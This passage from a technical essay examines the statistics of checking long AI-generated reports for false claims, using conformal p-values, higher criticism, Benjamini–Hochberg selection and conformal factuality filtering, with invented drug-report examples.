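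- Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, considers items that differ in how much data there is about them. Plain higher criticism is not optimal there. It becomes optimal if one computes it only on the items with enough data, tries several definitions of "enough", and takes the largest result. A gate could do the same with claims for which the search returned plenty of evidence.
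- Kotekal extends the boundary to items with several measurements each, such as a probe score and an entailment score for the same claim. Reducing them to one p-value before testing may throw away useful information.

*Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) applies higher criticism to another task, choosing which measurements a classifier should rely on when most are useless. It finds a boundary that depends on the number of classes.

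### A single false claim

The hardest case is a report with one false claim. Then K = 1 and β = 1, so the required shift is √(2 log n), the score of the most suspicious true claim. Combining scores doesn't help, because only the false claim's score contains any evidence.

The AUROC is the chance that a random false claim scores higher than a random true one. If both kinds of score are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the means differ by μ, the difference between the two scores has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). The table gives the AUROC for three lengths, along with the power of the largest-score test at a 5% false-alarm rate (own arithmetic).

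| Claims | Required shift | Equivalent AUROC | Power at that shift | AUROC needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.984 | 43% | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.996 | 46% | 0.9995 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.999 | 48% | 0.9999 |

When a report is 100 times as long, a false claim's score has to stand out only about 40% further, but the checker has to eliminate nearly all of its remaining ranking errors, as measured by AUROC. It can rank a true claim above the false one at most 1.6% of the time in a report of 100 claims, and only about 0.1% of the time in a report of 10,000. Even at these error rates, the gate would miss the false claim about half the time.

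The checkers described earlier fall far short of this. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested reached 0.90. At that level, a test based on the largest score would detect a single false claim among 100 in about 12% of reports, and no test could detect it in more than 16%. At 1,000 claims, these figures fall to 7% and 8% (own arithmetic).

The AUROC is an unreliable guide when some false claims are easier to detect than others. A checker might give half of all false claims a shift of 5 and be unable to distinguish the other half from true claims. Its AUROC would be only 0.75, but in a report of 1,000 claims it would catch a single error 46% of the time, because the errors it recognises score far above the other claims. A checker that gives every false claim the same modest shift can also have an AUROC of 0.75, yet it would catch the error about 5% of the time, the same as holding reports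 at random (own arithmetic). A checker's usefulness on a long report depends on how often it gives a false claim a score that almost no true claim gets. Developers of detectors could report this directly, as sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

### What the theory can tell us about 50 claims

The results about the boundary hold as n grows without limit, and a report of 50 claims is far from that. One false claim in 50 corresponds to a β of 1, two to 0.82 and three to 0.72. Going from two false claims to three therefore moves a report from the region where the largest score is optimal to the one where higher criticism is supposed to beat it. The second region covers only three to seven false claims, and with eight, sums of scores should already work.

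The approximate critical values are also badly wrong. The simplest formula, √(2 log log n), gives 1.65 for 50 claims, but the true value is about 4.8. Walther tested a more refined approximation on 100 scores. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, higher criticism flagged 20.8% of the clean lists and Berk–Jones flagged 7.2%. Even with a million scores, higher criticism flagged 18%.

Walther also explains why the approximation fails. Its proofs rely on the first log⁵ n or so p-values having no effect on the maximum, but in practice the first few often decide it. For a report with 50 claims, log⁵ n is 916, and it doesn't fall below half of n until n exceeds about a million.

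Higher criticism and Berk–Jones gain power slowly as the list of scores grows. In Walther's simulations, both tests had low power even at a million scores over much of the range where, in theory, they succeed once the list is long enough. Increasing the list from 10,000 to a million scores changed their power by less than the difference between the two tests. Donoho and Jin give a similar example with about √n signals and r = 0.05, which is above the detection boundary. Even with ten billion scores, the expected excess at the best cut-off is still below √(2 log log n).

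The boundary is therefore useful for understanding which kinds of evidence remain detectable in long reports, but it shouldn't be used to set a gate's threshold. For 50 claims, simulating the critical values takes a few seconds, and the power of several tests can be compared by planting two or three high scores among 50 ordinary ones. The upper limit from the variance of L also holds at this length. With two false claims and an AUROC of 0.90, it is 39%, so even the best test would release most of the flawed reports.

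## Turning checker scores into valid p-values

Higher criticism, Berk–Jones and the Bonferroni test all start from p-values, and computing these requires the distribution of scores for true claims. In theory this distribution is known, usually N(0,1), but in fact-checking it is not. It differs depending on whether the checker is a web-search verifier, an entailment score or a probe, and it often has a long tail of obscure but correct details.

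Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) discuss the same problem for software that looks for unusual data points in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Anyone who knew the distribution of scores for ordinary points could easily convert a score into an exact p-value. When the score comes from a black-box model, a sample of ordinary points is the practical substitute for that distribution.

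### Ranking a claim among known true claims

For fact-checking, the sample is a calibration set of m claims that people have labelled as true. The checker scores all of them. The conformal p-value of a new claim is then

p = (1 + number of calibration claims that look at least as suspicious)/(1 + m)

Suppose the claim with the wrong Zorvadine dose scores 0.93, and 20 of 1,000 calibration claims score at least that high. The dose claim's p-value is then 21/1,001, or about 0.021. If the claim about the invented Oslo trial scores higher than all 1,000 calibration claims, its p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

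These p-values are valid if a new true claim is exchangeable with the calibration claims, which means every ordering of the m + 1 scores is equally likely. A true claim then has the same chance of ranking first as of ranking 500th, so its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores and any checker, but with a bad checker, false claims rarely get small p-values.

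The 1 in the numerator counts the new claim itself. Without it, the claim about the Oslo trial would have a p-value of zero, and so would any true claim that happened to outscore the whole calibration set. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) points out that such zeros make p-values invalid.

### How many labelled claims this takes

With m labelled true claims, a claim's conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(m + 1), however suspicious the claim looks. In a report of 1,000 claims, the Bonferroni test at the 5% level needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which requires about 20,000 labelled true claims (own arithmetic).

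| Labelled true claims | Smallest possible p-value | Longest report the Bonferroni test can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50 claims |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 250 claims |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 | 1,000 claims |
| 200,000 | 0.000005 | 10,000 claims |

At two minutes per claim, labelling 20,000 claims takes about 670 hours. The labels also have to be nearly perfect. With a calibration set of the minimum size, a claim raises the alarm only if it scores higher than every calibration claim. If the set contains a false claim that was mislabelled as true and scores higher than the claim being checked, the checked claim can't raise the alarm.

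Higher criticism has a similar limit. If the report and the calibration set each contain 1,000 claims, about one true claim will get the smallest possible p-value by chance. At least six claims would have to outscore the entire calibration set to push the statistic past 4.77, its critical value for 1,000 independent p-values. For a single claim to push it that high, the calibration set would need about 25,000 claims (own arithmetic).

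Fewer labels are enough when several false claims stand out. Mary and Roquain derive a rule of thumb for procedures that control the false discovery rate at level q. Such a procedure needs about n/(qk) labelled claims for calibration, where n is the number of claims tested and k is the number of signals it would find if the true distribution were known. For 1,000 claims and a q of 10%, that is 10,000 labelled claims if one false claim is detectable and 500 if 20 are. They also prove that when the calibration set is much smaller than the number of tests, no procedure can both control the false discovery rate and, in general, match the power available when the distribution is known.

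Their own application is a search for faint galaxies, with about 3.3 million tests and a calibration sample of about the same size. The astronomers got that sample with little extra work by treating dips in the same data as examples of noise, but there is no obvious equivalent way to get a sample of true claims.

### Claims in the same report

True claims about an obscure drug may all look suspicious because the web has little information about it. Their p-values will then all be low. This can cause false alarms in Fisher's method, the mean and the count of flags, because their thresholds assume the claims are independent. Higher criticism can also raise false alarms if its critical value comes from simulating independent p-values.

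The Bonferroni test remains valid however the p-values depend on each other, provided each p-value is valid by itself. To make each one valid, the calibration set should contain one randomly chosen true claim per report. Claims from the same report tend to have similar scores, so 20,000 claims from 200 reports contain less information than 20,000 independent claims would.

A more general fix is to treat the whole response as one data point. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this in experiments on medical questions, where each data point consists of a prompt, the response, all its claims and their labels. A release gate could similarly compute any statistic, including higher criticism, for a set of clean reports and rank the new report's value among theirs. Dependence between claims within a report then doesn't invalidate the p-value, because the clean reports have it too.

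Nineteen clean reports are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/20. But 19 reports of 1,000 claims each contain 19,000 claims to label, almost as many as the Bonferroni test needs. Clean reports of that length are also rare. If 0.8% of claims are false and errors are independent, only about one in 3,000 has no errors (own arithmetic), so someone would probably have to correct the calibration reports first.

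A false claim can also make a checker more likely to flag the true claims around it. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) tested a checker on three AI agents that run a simulated power grid by forecasting, estimating the state of the grid and dispatching power. With p-values that should flag 5% of true claims, the checker flagged 5.07% at time steps without a planted error and 16.7% of the true claims that shared a time step with a false one. For a target false discovery rate of 10%, the measured rate was 10.7% at steps without planted errors and 46.8% at steps with them.

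The checker compares the agents' numbers with one another using the physics of the grid, so one wrong number makes correct ones look inconsistent. This breaks the condition in *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) that, given the scores of the false items, the true items must be exchangeable with the calibration set. A text checker that reads claims in context could have the same problem, for example if the wrong 80 mg dose makes the correct dose for kidney patients look doubtful. The extra flags may lead an editor to change true claims, but they don't harm a release gate, because they appear only in reports that the gate should hold anyway.

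### One calibration set for every claim

A report's conformal p-values are dependent even if its claims are independent, because all the p-values are computed from the same calibration set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why the dependence is positive. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually few suspicious-looking claims, every p-value in the report will tend to be too small.

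Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two true claims have a correlation of exactly 1/(m + 2), where m is the number of calibration claims, even after the same function, such as a logarithm, is applied to both. This correlation is tiny, but a report of 1,000 claims has about half a million pairs. Together, they make the variance of a sum over n claims about 1 + n/m times what it would be if the p-values were independent. For Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level, the real false-alarm rate approaches 20.5% when there are three times as many tested claims as calibration claims. By the same formula, the rate for 1,000 tested claims is about 12% with 1,000 calibration claims and 5.4% with 20,000 (own arithmetic).

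They also give a correction. If F is Fisher's usual sum, −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values, and c = √(1 + n/m), one compares

(F + 2n(c − 1))/c

with the usual threshold. In *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025), this corrected test was the most powerful test for the presence of any outlier in every case tried. It still has Fisher's weakness when a long report contains only a few false claims.

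Higher criticism needs a new critical value, because the number of p-values below each cut-off varies more than the standard formula assumes. With n = 1,000 claims to check and m = 1,000 calibration claims, the standard deviation of that number is about 41% larger (own arithmetic). *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses the fact that the joint distribution of p-values for true items depends only on n and m, as long as all the scores are exchangeable. Simulation can therefore still give the critical value for a release gate. Each run now draws m + n random numbers, treats the first m as the calibration set and ranks the other n against them to get their p-values.

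Song and colleagues use the simulations to bound the share of wrong selections at every threshold at once, so a user can choose the threshold after seeing the data. In their comparison, which used 100 tests and 100 calibration points, bounds based on higher criticism were much tighter at small p-values than an earlier bound that adds the same margin everywhere.

The Bonferroni and Simes tests need no correction when the p-values share a calibration set. The Simes test flags the text if, for some i, the i-th smallest of the n p-values is at most 0.05i/n. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for selecting individual claims also keeps its guarantee under the positive dependence that the shared set creates.

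However, all these guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets, and a gate uses only one. Bates and colleagues describe how much the actual false-alarm rate varies between sets. For a Bonferroni test on 1,000 claims with the minimum of about 20,000 labels, roughly one calibration set in seven would make the gate hold back more than 9.5% of clean reports instead of the intended 5% (own arithmetic).

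Their repair raises every p-value just enough that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, all of them are valid for the calibration set at hand. If the claims themselves are independent, the adjusted p-values can be used in any test that assumes independence. With 1,000 calibration points, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.038. A Bonferroni test on 1,000 claims would then need about 92,000 labelled claims for calibration (own arithmetic). Giving each tested claim its own part of the calibration set would also remove the dependence, but 20,000 labels divided among 1,000 claims leaves 20 each, so no p-value could be below 1/21.

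### Topic, position and length

Drift is the most serious threat because it makes the individual p-values wrong, which invalidates every test, including Bonferroni. Suppose the calibration claims come from short answers about well-known drugs. A long report on Zorvadine will contain more minor details than those answers do, and true details of this kind tend to get entailment scores that look like those of invented claims, so they will get small p-values.

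An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between types of claim. When Bahi and Masrur pooled all their calibration claims, the checker flagged 5.0% of true claims overall, but the rate for the six types ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. Ranking each claim only against true claims of its own type narrowed the range to between 4.8% and 7.7%. A text checker could separate doses, dates and citations in the same way, or early and late claims. However, the smallest possible p-value, 1/(m + 1), then depends on the number of labels in each group, so ten groups need ten times as many labels to reach the same minimum.

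Another repair gives more weight to calibration claims that resemble those in the report. If late claims make up 50% of the calibration set but 90% of the report, each late calibration claim gets a weight of 1.8 and each early one 0.2. The p-value is then the combined weight of the new claim and the calibration claims that look at least as suspicious, divided by the combined weight of the new claim and all the calibration claims. This works only if the weights are right and true claims of the same kind have the same distribution of scores in the calibration set and the report. Weighting can't help with topics that the calibration set doesn't cover.

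Weighted p-values are valid one at a time, so a Bonferroni test can use them. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) settled an open question by proving that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its target false discovery rate when it uses them. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration points, eight tests and a target of 10%, the actual false discovery rate is 11.4%. That example needs extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim also derives a lower target that guarantees the rate stays within the original one.

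When drift happens over time, the calibration set can change with it. In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) update the set as people find out which past items were true or false. They list screening language-model output as one application. A publisher that verifies claims every day could do this with little extra work. But if its staff verify only flagged claims, the calibration set will contain too many true claims that look suspicious, unless the method accounts for that.

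### A lower bound on the number of false claims

With conformal p-values, a checker can also put a lower bound on the number of false claims without identifying them. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) does this with closed testing, which in principle tests every subset of the claims for a false one. If the largest subset in which the test detects no false claim contains n − d of the n claims, then at least d claims are false, at the chosen confidence level.

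One of the two invented reports used to illustrate higher criticism had five claims with a p-value of 0.001 and 95 with evenly spread p-values. Suppose closed testing applies the Simes test at the 5% level to subsets of these 100 claims. Any subset of 97 or more includes at least two of the five suspicious claims. Its second-smallest p-value is therefore 0.001, which is low enough for the test to reject the hypothesis that every claim in the subset is true (the threshold for a subset of 97 is 0.05 × 2/97, or about 0.00103). The test does not reject that hypothesis for a subset of 96 that includes only one suspicious claim, so we can conclude with 95% confidence that at least four of the 100 claims are false (own arithmetic).

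In the other report, six claims had a p-value of 0.01. The Simes test detects nothing and the bound is zero, while Fisher's method, with a large calibration set, gives a bound of one. Magnani and colleagues therefore include several tests: Simes for a few strong signals, Fisher for many weak ones, and the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which is equivalent to averaging the conformal p-values. Their system, ACODE, chooses among these tests and several scoring models. It chooses using separate data and a pool that mixes calibration and test points, so that picking the most favourable combination doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate.

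A report of 100 claims has about 10³⁰ subsets, but shortcuts make the calculation fast. With Simes tests, the time for n claims grows only as n log n. The bound holds for every part of the report at once, so an editor can look at the results before choosing a chapter and asking how many errors it contains.

Magnani and colleagues tested ACODE on 10,000 data points from simulated particle collisions in the 2020 Large Hadron Collider Olympics. Its bounds on the number of unusual events were much more informative than the number of events that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could identify individually. They leave out closed-testing bounds based on higher criticism because those require independent p-values. Their method still requires the true claims to be exchangeable with the calibration set, and claims from a single report may not meet that requirement.

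### Several scores for one prompt

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) applies conformal p-values to language models. Its detector combines four scores for a single prompt and does not test many claims in one response.

The model answers each prompt 20 times, and all four scores measure how much the answers disagree. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. A variant called alpha semantic entropy forms the groups differently. The spectral eigenvalue score treats the answers as a network linked by similarity, and lexical similarity measures how much wording they share. The detector then works as follows:

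1. It converts each score into a conformal p-value, using a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. It sorts the four p-values from smallest to largest.
3. It flags the prompt if, for some j, the j-th smallest is at most (α/((1 + ε)(1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼))) × j/4.

Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate and ε is a safety margin for random variation in the calibration set. The sum of fractions, about 2.08, allows for any dependence among the scores. With α = 10% and ε = 0, the four thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048 (own arithmetic).

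The number of calibration prompts needed depends only on α, ε, the number of scores and the probability δ that the guarantee fails, not on the model or the dataset. I calculate that about 1,700 prompts are needed with δ = 10% and ε = 1, which halves the thresholds. Li and colleagues mostly used 1,000, which they acknowledge is too few for a strong guarantee. They also adjusted the thresholds empirically to produce a false-alarm rate of 10%, so their experiments measure how well the combination detects errors but don't test whether the guarantee holds.

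They tested four open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters on 7,983 short questions from CoQA and 9,960 from TriviaQA. They counted a prompt as correctly answered if at least 18 of its 20 answers overlapped enough with the reference wording. The table gives the share of the other prompts that each method flagged at a false-alarm rate of 10%, as a range over the four models.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA |
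|---|---|---|
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61–68% | 85–89% |
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56–71% | 78–90% |
| Lexical similarity | 40–73% | 30–57% |
| All four combined | 57–71% | 82–91% |

The combination was the best method for three of the four models on TriviaQA, but slightly worse than the best single score for all four on CoQA. It is more reliable than choosing one score, because a user wouldn't know in advance which score would work well. Lexical similarity, for example, was the best score for two models on CoQA and the worst for all four on TriviaQA. Using 3,000 calibration prompts from both datasets improved most results slightly. This is only weak evidence that drift is harmless, since the empirical thresholds would have hidden any change in the false-alarm rate.

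We can infer little about long reports from these results. At a false-alarm rate of 10% per claim, the detector would flag about ten claims in a report of 100 true claims. It could still provide the p-value for each claim in a larger test, but allowing for dependence worsens the resolution limit. For a Bonferroni test on 1,000 claims, it would need about 42,000 labelled true claims if all four scores of a false claim were extreme, and about 167,000 if only one was (own arithmetic).

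## Locating false claims and filtering them out

When a gate holds back a report, an editor can look for the false claims and correct them, or software can delete every doubtful claim and release the rest. Both tasks have methods with statistical guarantees, but the guarantees protect against opposite mistakes, and the report's length affects them differently.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

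Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the standard method for selecting individual items in 1995. The user chooses a target q for the false discovery rate, such as 5%, and then follows four steps:

1. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest p-value a limit of q × i/n.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag the claims with the i smallest p-values.

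If nearly all n claims are true, about nt of them will have p-values at or below a cut-off t by chance. If R claims fall at or below t, the share that are there by chance is therefore roughly nt/R. The procedure enforces the limit by using the highest cut-off at which this estimated share is no more than q.

Case A was the invented report of 100 claims in which five have a p-value of 0.001. At a target of 5%, the smallest p-value exceeds its limit of 0.0005, but the fifth is within its limit of 0.0025. The sixth p-value is 1/96, well above its limit of 0.003, and all later ones also exceed theirs. The procedure flags every claim up to the largest i that passes, so it flags the first five.

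In case B, six claims have a p-value of 0.01, but the limit for the sixth is 0.003, so the procedure flags nothing. To flag any, it would need 20 claims with that p-value or a target of just over 15%. At that target it would flag seven claims, including an unremarkable one (own arithmetic). Higher criticism flagged both reports as a whole, so there is good reason to hold the case B report at the gate, even though the editor gets no list of claims to fix.

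The procedure can also be used as a gate that holds a report whenever any claim is flagged. Every flag in a clean report is wrong, so the false discovery rate for clean reports equals the probability of flagging anything. The gate therefore holds at most 5% of clean reports. It makes the same decisions as the Simes test, and like that test it misses case B.

### Finding false claims takes a stronger signal

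In the sparse mixture model, locating the false claims requires a stronger signal than detecting that some exist. About n^(1 − β) claims are false, and each scores about √(2r log n). If an editor flags every claim that scores above √(2s log n), about n^(1 − s) true claims will exceed that cut-off by chance. The false claims can outnumber these true claims only if s is greater than β, and most false claims exceed the cut-off only if r is greater than s. Both conditions can hold only when r is greater than β, whereas detection requires r to exceed only β − ½ over much of the range of β.

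When r is a little below β, the highest scores may still come from false claims, so the editor finds a few and misses the rest. When β is between ½ and ¾ and r is lower still but above the detection boundary, a test can show that a long report contains false claims, but no cut-off produces a list made up mostly of false claims.

If K is the number of false claims, the condition r > β means that the shift μ must exceed √(2 log(n/K)). The table uses my own calculations to compare this threshold with the shift needed for detection.

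| Claims | False claims | Shift needed to detect them | Shift needed to find most of them | AUROC at the larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.86 | 2.80 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.18 | 2.45 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.54 | 3.53 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.96 | 2.80 | 0.976 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 3.11 | 4.13 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1.18 | 3.26 | 0.989 |

Like the detection boundary, these are limits for very long lists. With two false claims in 100 and a shift of 2.80, an editor who sets the cut-off at 2.80 finds half of the false claims, and about one in five of the flagged claims is true.

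The localisation shift depends only on K/n, the share of claims that are false. If that share is 2%, the shift is 2.80 at every length, so a longer report gives the editor more work but doesn't make each false claim harder to find. At that fixed share, detection gets easier with length. If the number of false claims stays at two, both detection and localisation get harder as the report gets longer.

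A checker with an AUROC of 0.90 has a shift of 1.8, which is too small to find false claims in any of these reports. For the drug report, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would flag a given false claim about 7% of the time. The rate falls to about 2% when two of 1,000 claims are false (own arithmetic).

### Stricter rules and dependent claims

Family-wise control is stricter than FDR control because it limits the probability of flagging even one true claim. With the Bonferroni cut-off, which is 0.0005 for 100 claims, an editor would flag nothing in case A. Family-wise control makes sense if a flag triggers something drastic, such as an automatic public correction. An editor who only has to look up each flagged claim can tolerate some wrong flags and will usually prefer the longer list from FDR control.

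The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent p-values and for the positive dependence that a shared calibration set creates, but claims in the same report may depend on each other in other ways. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure remains valid under any dependence if every limit is divided by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. This sum is about 5.2 for 100 claims, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000. In case A, the division lowers the fifth limit from 0.0025 to 0.00048, and the procedure flags nothing.

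The correction is a poor choice when errors are rare. With 100 claims, the corrected limit for the i-th smallest p-value is i/5.2 times the Bonferroni cut-off, so the correction is stricter than Bonferroni if five or fewer claims have unusually small p-values. Bonferroni also allows any dependence between the p-values and gives a stronger guarantee.

*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) allows for dependence in another way, by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis and averages at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. For n items and a target FDR of q, the procedure selects the k items with the largest e-values if the k-th largest is at least n/(qk). Its FDR guarantee holds under any dependence. The conformal version divides an item's score by the average of that score and the calibration scores, so with m calibration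 items the e-value can't exceed m + 1. Flagging one claim in 1,000 at an FDR of 5% requires an e-value of 20,000, and therefore about 20,000 labelled claims, the same number as the Bonferroni test (own arithmetic).

The main purpose of Zhu and Simeone's method is to let the user choose a list after seeing the data. The standard guarantee requires the user to set a target share of wrong selections in advance, but an editor may only have time to check ten claims. The method attaches an estimated share of wrong selections to each possible list. Whichever list the user picks, the true share divided by the estimate averages at most 1. When Zhu and Simeone instead chose the target after looking at the data and reported it as the estimate, the ratio averaged more than 1. Their real datasets covered recruitment, molecules and shuttle sensors, so the length of the lists for claims in text is still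 unknown.

### Two guarantees called FDR control

So far, a wrong selection has meant flagging a true claim. Papers on filtering often use the same term for keeping a false one. In *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), for example, the aim is to select items that meet a requirement, so the null hypothesis for each item is that it fails the requirement. If the requirement is truth, the null hypothesis is that the claim is false, and a small p-value is a reason to keep the claim.

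| | FDR among flagged claims | FDR among kept claims |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The claim is true | The claim is false |
| Wrong selection | Flagging a true claim | Keeping a false claim |
| Small p-value | The claim looks worse than most true claims | The claim looks better than most false claims |
| Main beneficiary | An editor with limited time | A reader of the published text |
| Rate for the drug report | About 91% | About 0.5% |

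The last row uses the earlier example of a checker that flags 80.6% of false claims and 15.8% of true ones (own arithmetic). Of the roughly 17 claims it flags, 15.5 are true, so an editor reviewing them would waste most of their time. Of the roughly 83 claims it leaves, 0.4 are false on average. A paper could therefore accurately report either an excellent or a terrible FDR for the same checker, depending on whether it calculates FDR for the claims left or the claims flagged.

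Neither guarantee implies the other. In case B, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags nothing, so it flags no true claims, but any false claims stay in the report. A filter that deletes 99 claims and keeps one true claim leaves no false claims in the report, even if most of the claims it deleted were true.

The p-values are also different. In the approach that Hao and colleagues extend, the p-value for keeping a claim is roughly

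(1 + number of false calibration claims that look at least as trustworthy)/(1 + number of all calibration claims)

If 20 of 1,000 calibration claims are false, no claim can have a p-value above 21/1,001, or about 0.021. At a target of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore keeps all 100 claims in the drug report, including the wrong dose. This meets the target, because only 2% of them are false. A guarantee on the share of false claims has an effect only if the target is below the model's existing error rate.

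Hao and colleagues also prove that such guarantees can fail when a user combines selections. Keeping only the items that pass both of two selections, or all the items that pass either, can push the rate above the target. In one simulation with a target of 30%, a simple combination produced a rate of 37.7%. A publisher who requires a claim to pass two selections should therefore calibrate the combined rule.

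### Deleting claims until none is false

A reader of the drug report would want a stronger guarantee, that no false claim remains. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, provide one that holds with a chosen probability 1 − α. Their method, conformal factuality, takes a set of N calibration answers and works as follows:

1. Split each calibration answer into claims, have people label them, and give each claim a confidence score.
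2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which deleting everything below it leaves no false claim. This threshold is just above the score of the answer's most convincing false claim.
3. Sort the N thresholds from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below this threshold, and have a language model join the remaining claims into text.

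In the Zorvadine paragraph, the false claims scored 0.40 and 0.15, so a threshold just above 0.40 would remove both. If the calibration answers included more convincing false claims, the threshold might be 0.90. The filter would then also delete the correct dose for kidney patients, which scored 0.85.

The proof uses the same ranking argument as conformal p-values. If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, its own safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions in the ranking. It is therefore no higher than the chosen threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and in that case no false claim survives. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration answers, or nine for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee, however many claims each answer contains. The guarantee holds even with a bad checker, but the filter then deletes nearly everything.

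Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sets: FActScore biographies, Google search questions and maths problems. They labelled the claims themselves. Their best practical score counted how often a claim reappeared in five new answers. On the biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, but removed around half of the claims. On the search questions, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On the maths problems, it raised the share by a similar amount and removed only about 10% of the claims.

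In 1,000 random splits of each set into halves, the average results were close to the target, but the standard deviation was about nine percentage points. Each half had only 25 answers, so part of this variation is sampling noise in the test. The rest comes from differences between calibration sets. Anyone using the filter will have only one calibration set, so the filter's real success rate could be well below the target.

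Deleting a claim can also change the meaning of the claims around it. Suppose a paragraph gives a correct maximum dose of 40 mg and a correct lower maximum for kidney patients. If the filter deletes only the second claim, everything left is true, but a doctor may give a kidney patient too much. The guarantee covers false statements but not dangerous omissions.

### The price of length

If errors are independent, the chance that all k claims left after filtering are true is (1 − p)^k, where p is the error rate among those claims. For this chance to reach 90%, p can be at most about 1% if 10 claims remain, about 0.1% if 100 remain, and about 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 claims, if 1,000 remain.

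A guarantee on the share of false claims doesn't become stricter in this way. The table compares the two guarantees for a model that gets 2% of its claims wrong, assuming independent errors, normally distributed scores and a threshold set for each length. The last column applies a share guarantee of 1% using the weaker checker (own arithmetic).

| Claims | True claims kept, 90% chance of no false claim, μ = 1.8 | Same guarantee, μ = 4 | False claims left under the share guarantee |
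|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | over 99% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 57% | 99% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 93% | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 77% | 95 |

With the weaker checker, a 90% guarantee for a 1,000-claim report would require deleting almost four-fifths of the true claims. With the share guarantee, the filter keeps about 96% of the true claims at every report length, but leaves nine or ten errors in the 1,000-claim report. Even with a low average error rate, one of those errors could be serious, such as a wrong maximum dose.

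These figures assume a fixed share of false claims. If a report has only two false claims regardless of length, the filter with μ = 1.8 can always keep 57% of the true claims, because only false claims can violate the guarantee. In detection, by contrast, extra true claims make two false ones harder to notice. But the number of errors in model outputs seems to grow with length, so the table's figures probably apply to long reports.

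### Guarantees for different kinds of prompt

The guarantee from conformal factuality is an average over prompts, so a filter can do better than promised on easy topics and worse on hard ones. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses this by using quantile regression to set the filter's threshold from features of the prompt and response. If the features include membership of certain groups, a randomised version of the method gives the guarantee within each group.

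The conditional method was compared with a single threshold on short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, grouped by how many views each person's page had received. The single threshold failed more often for obscure people. The conditional method came close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

A second set of experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, with 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing in each of 100 splits. At a 90% guarantee, the filter kept 24% of claims when it used the score based on repeated answers. It kept 39% after Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores to maximise the number of claims kept. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, some of which language models had written, so the guarantee is relative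 to those labels.

The researchers also tried varying the guarantee. The user asks the system to keep about 70% of the claims, and the system reports the estimated probability that the remaining text has no errors. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the remaining text was error-free. A fuller answer with a weaker guarantee seems more useful than a nearly empty one, provided the reader sees the probability.

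The scores were so weak on the biographies that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer in their main tests. A fixed allowance is also a possible compromise for long reports, but allowing three errors in a 1,000-claim drug report is a much stricter standard than allowing three in a 20-claim biography.

### How much text the 2026 filters keep

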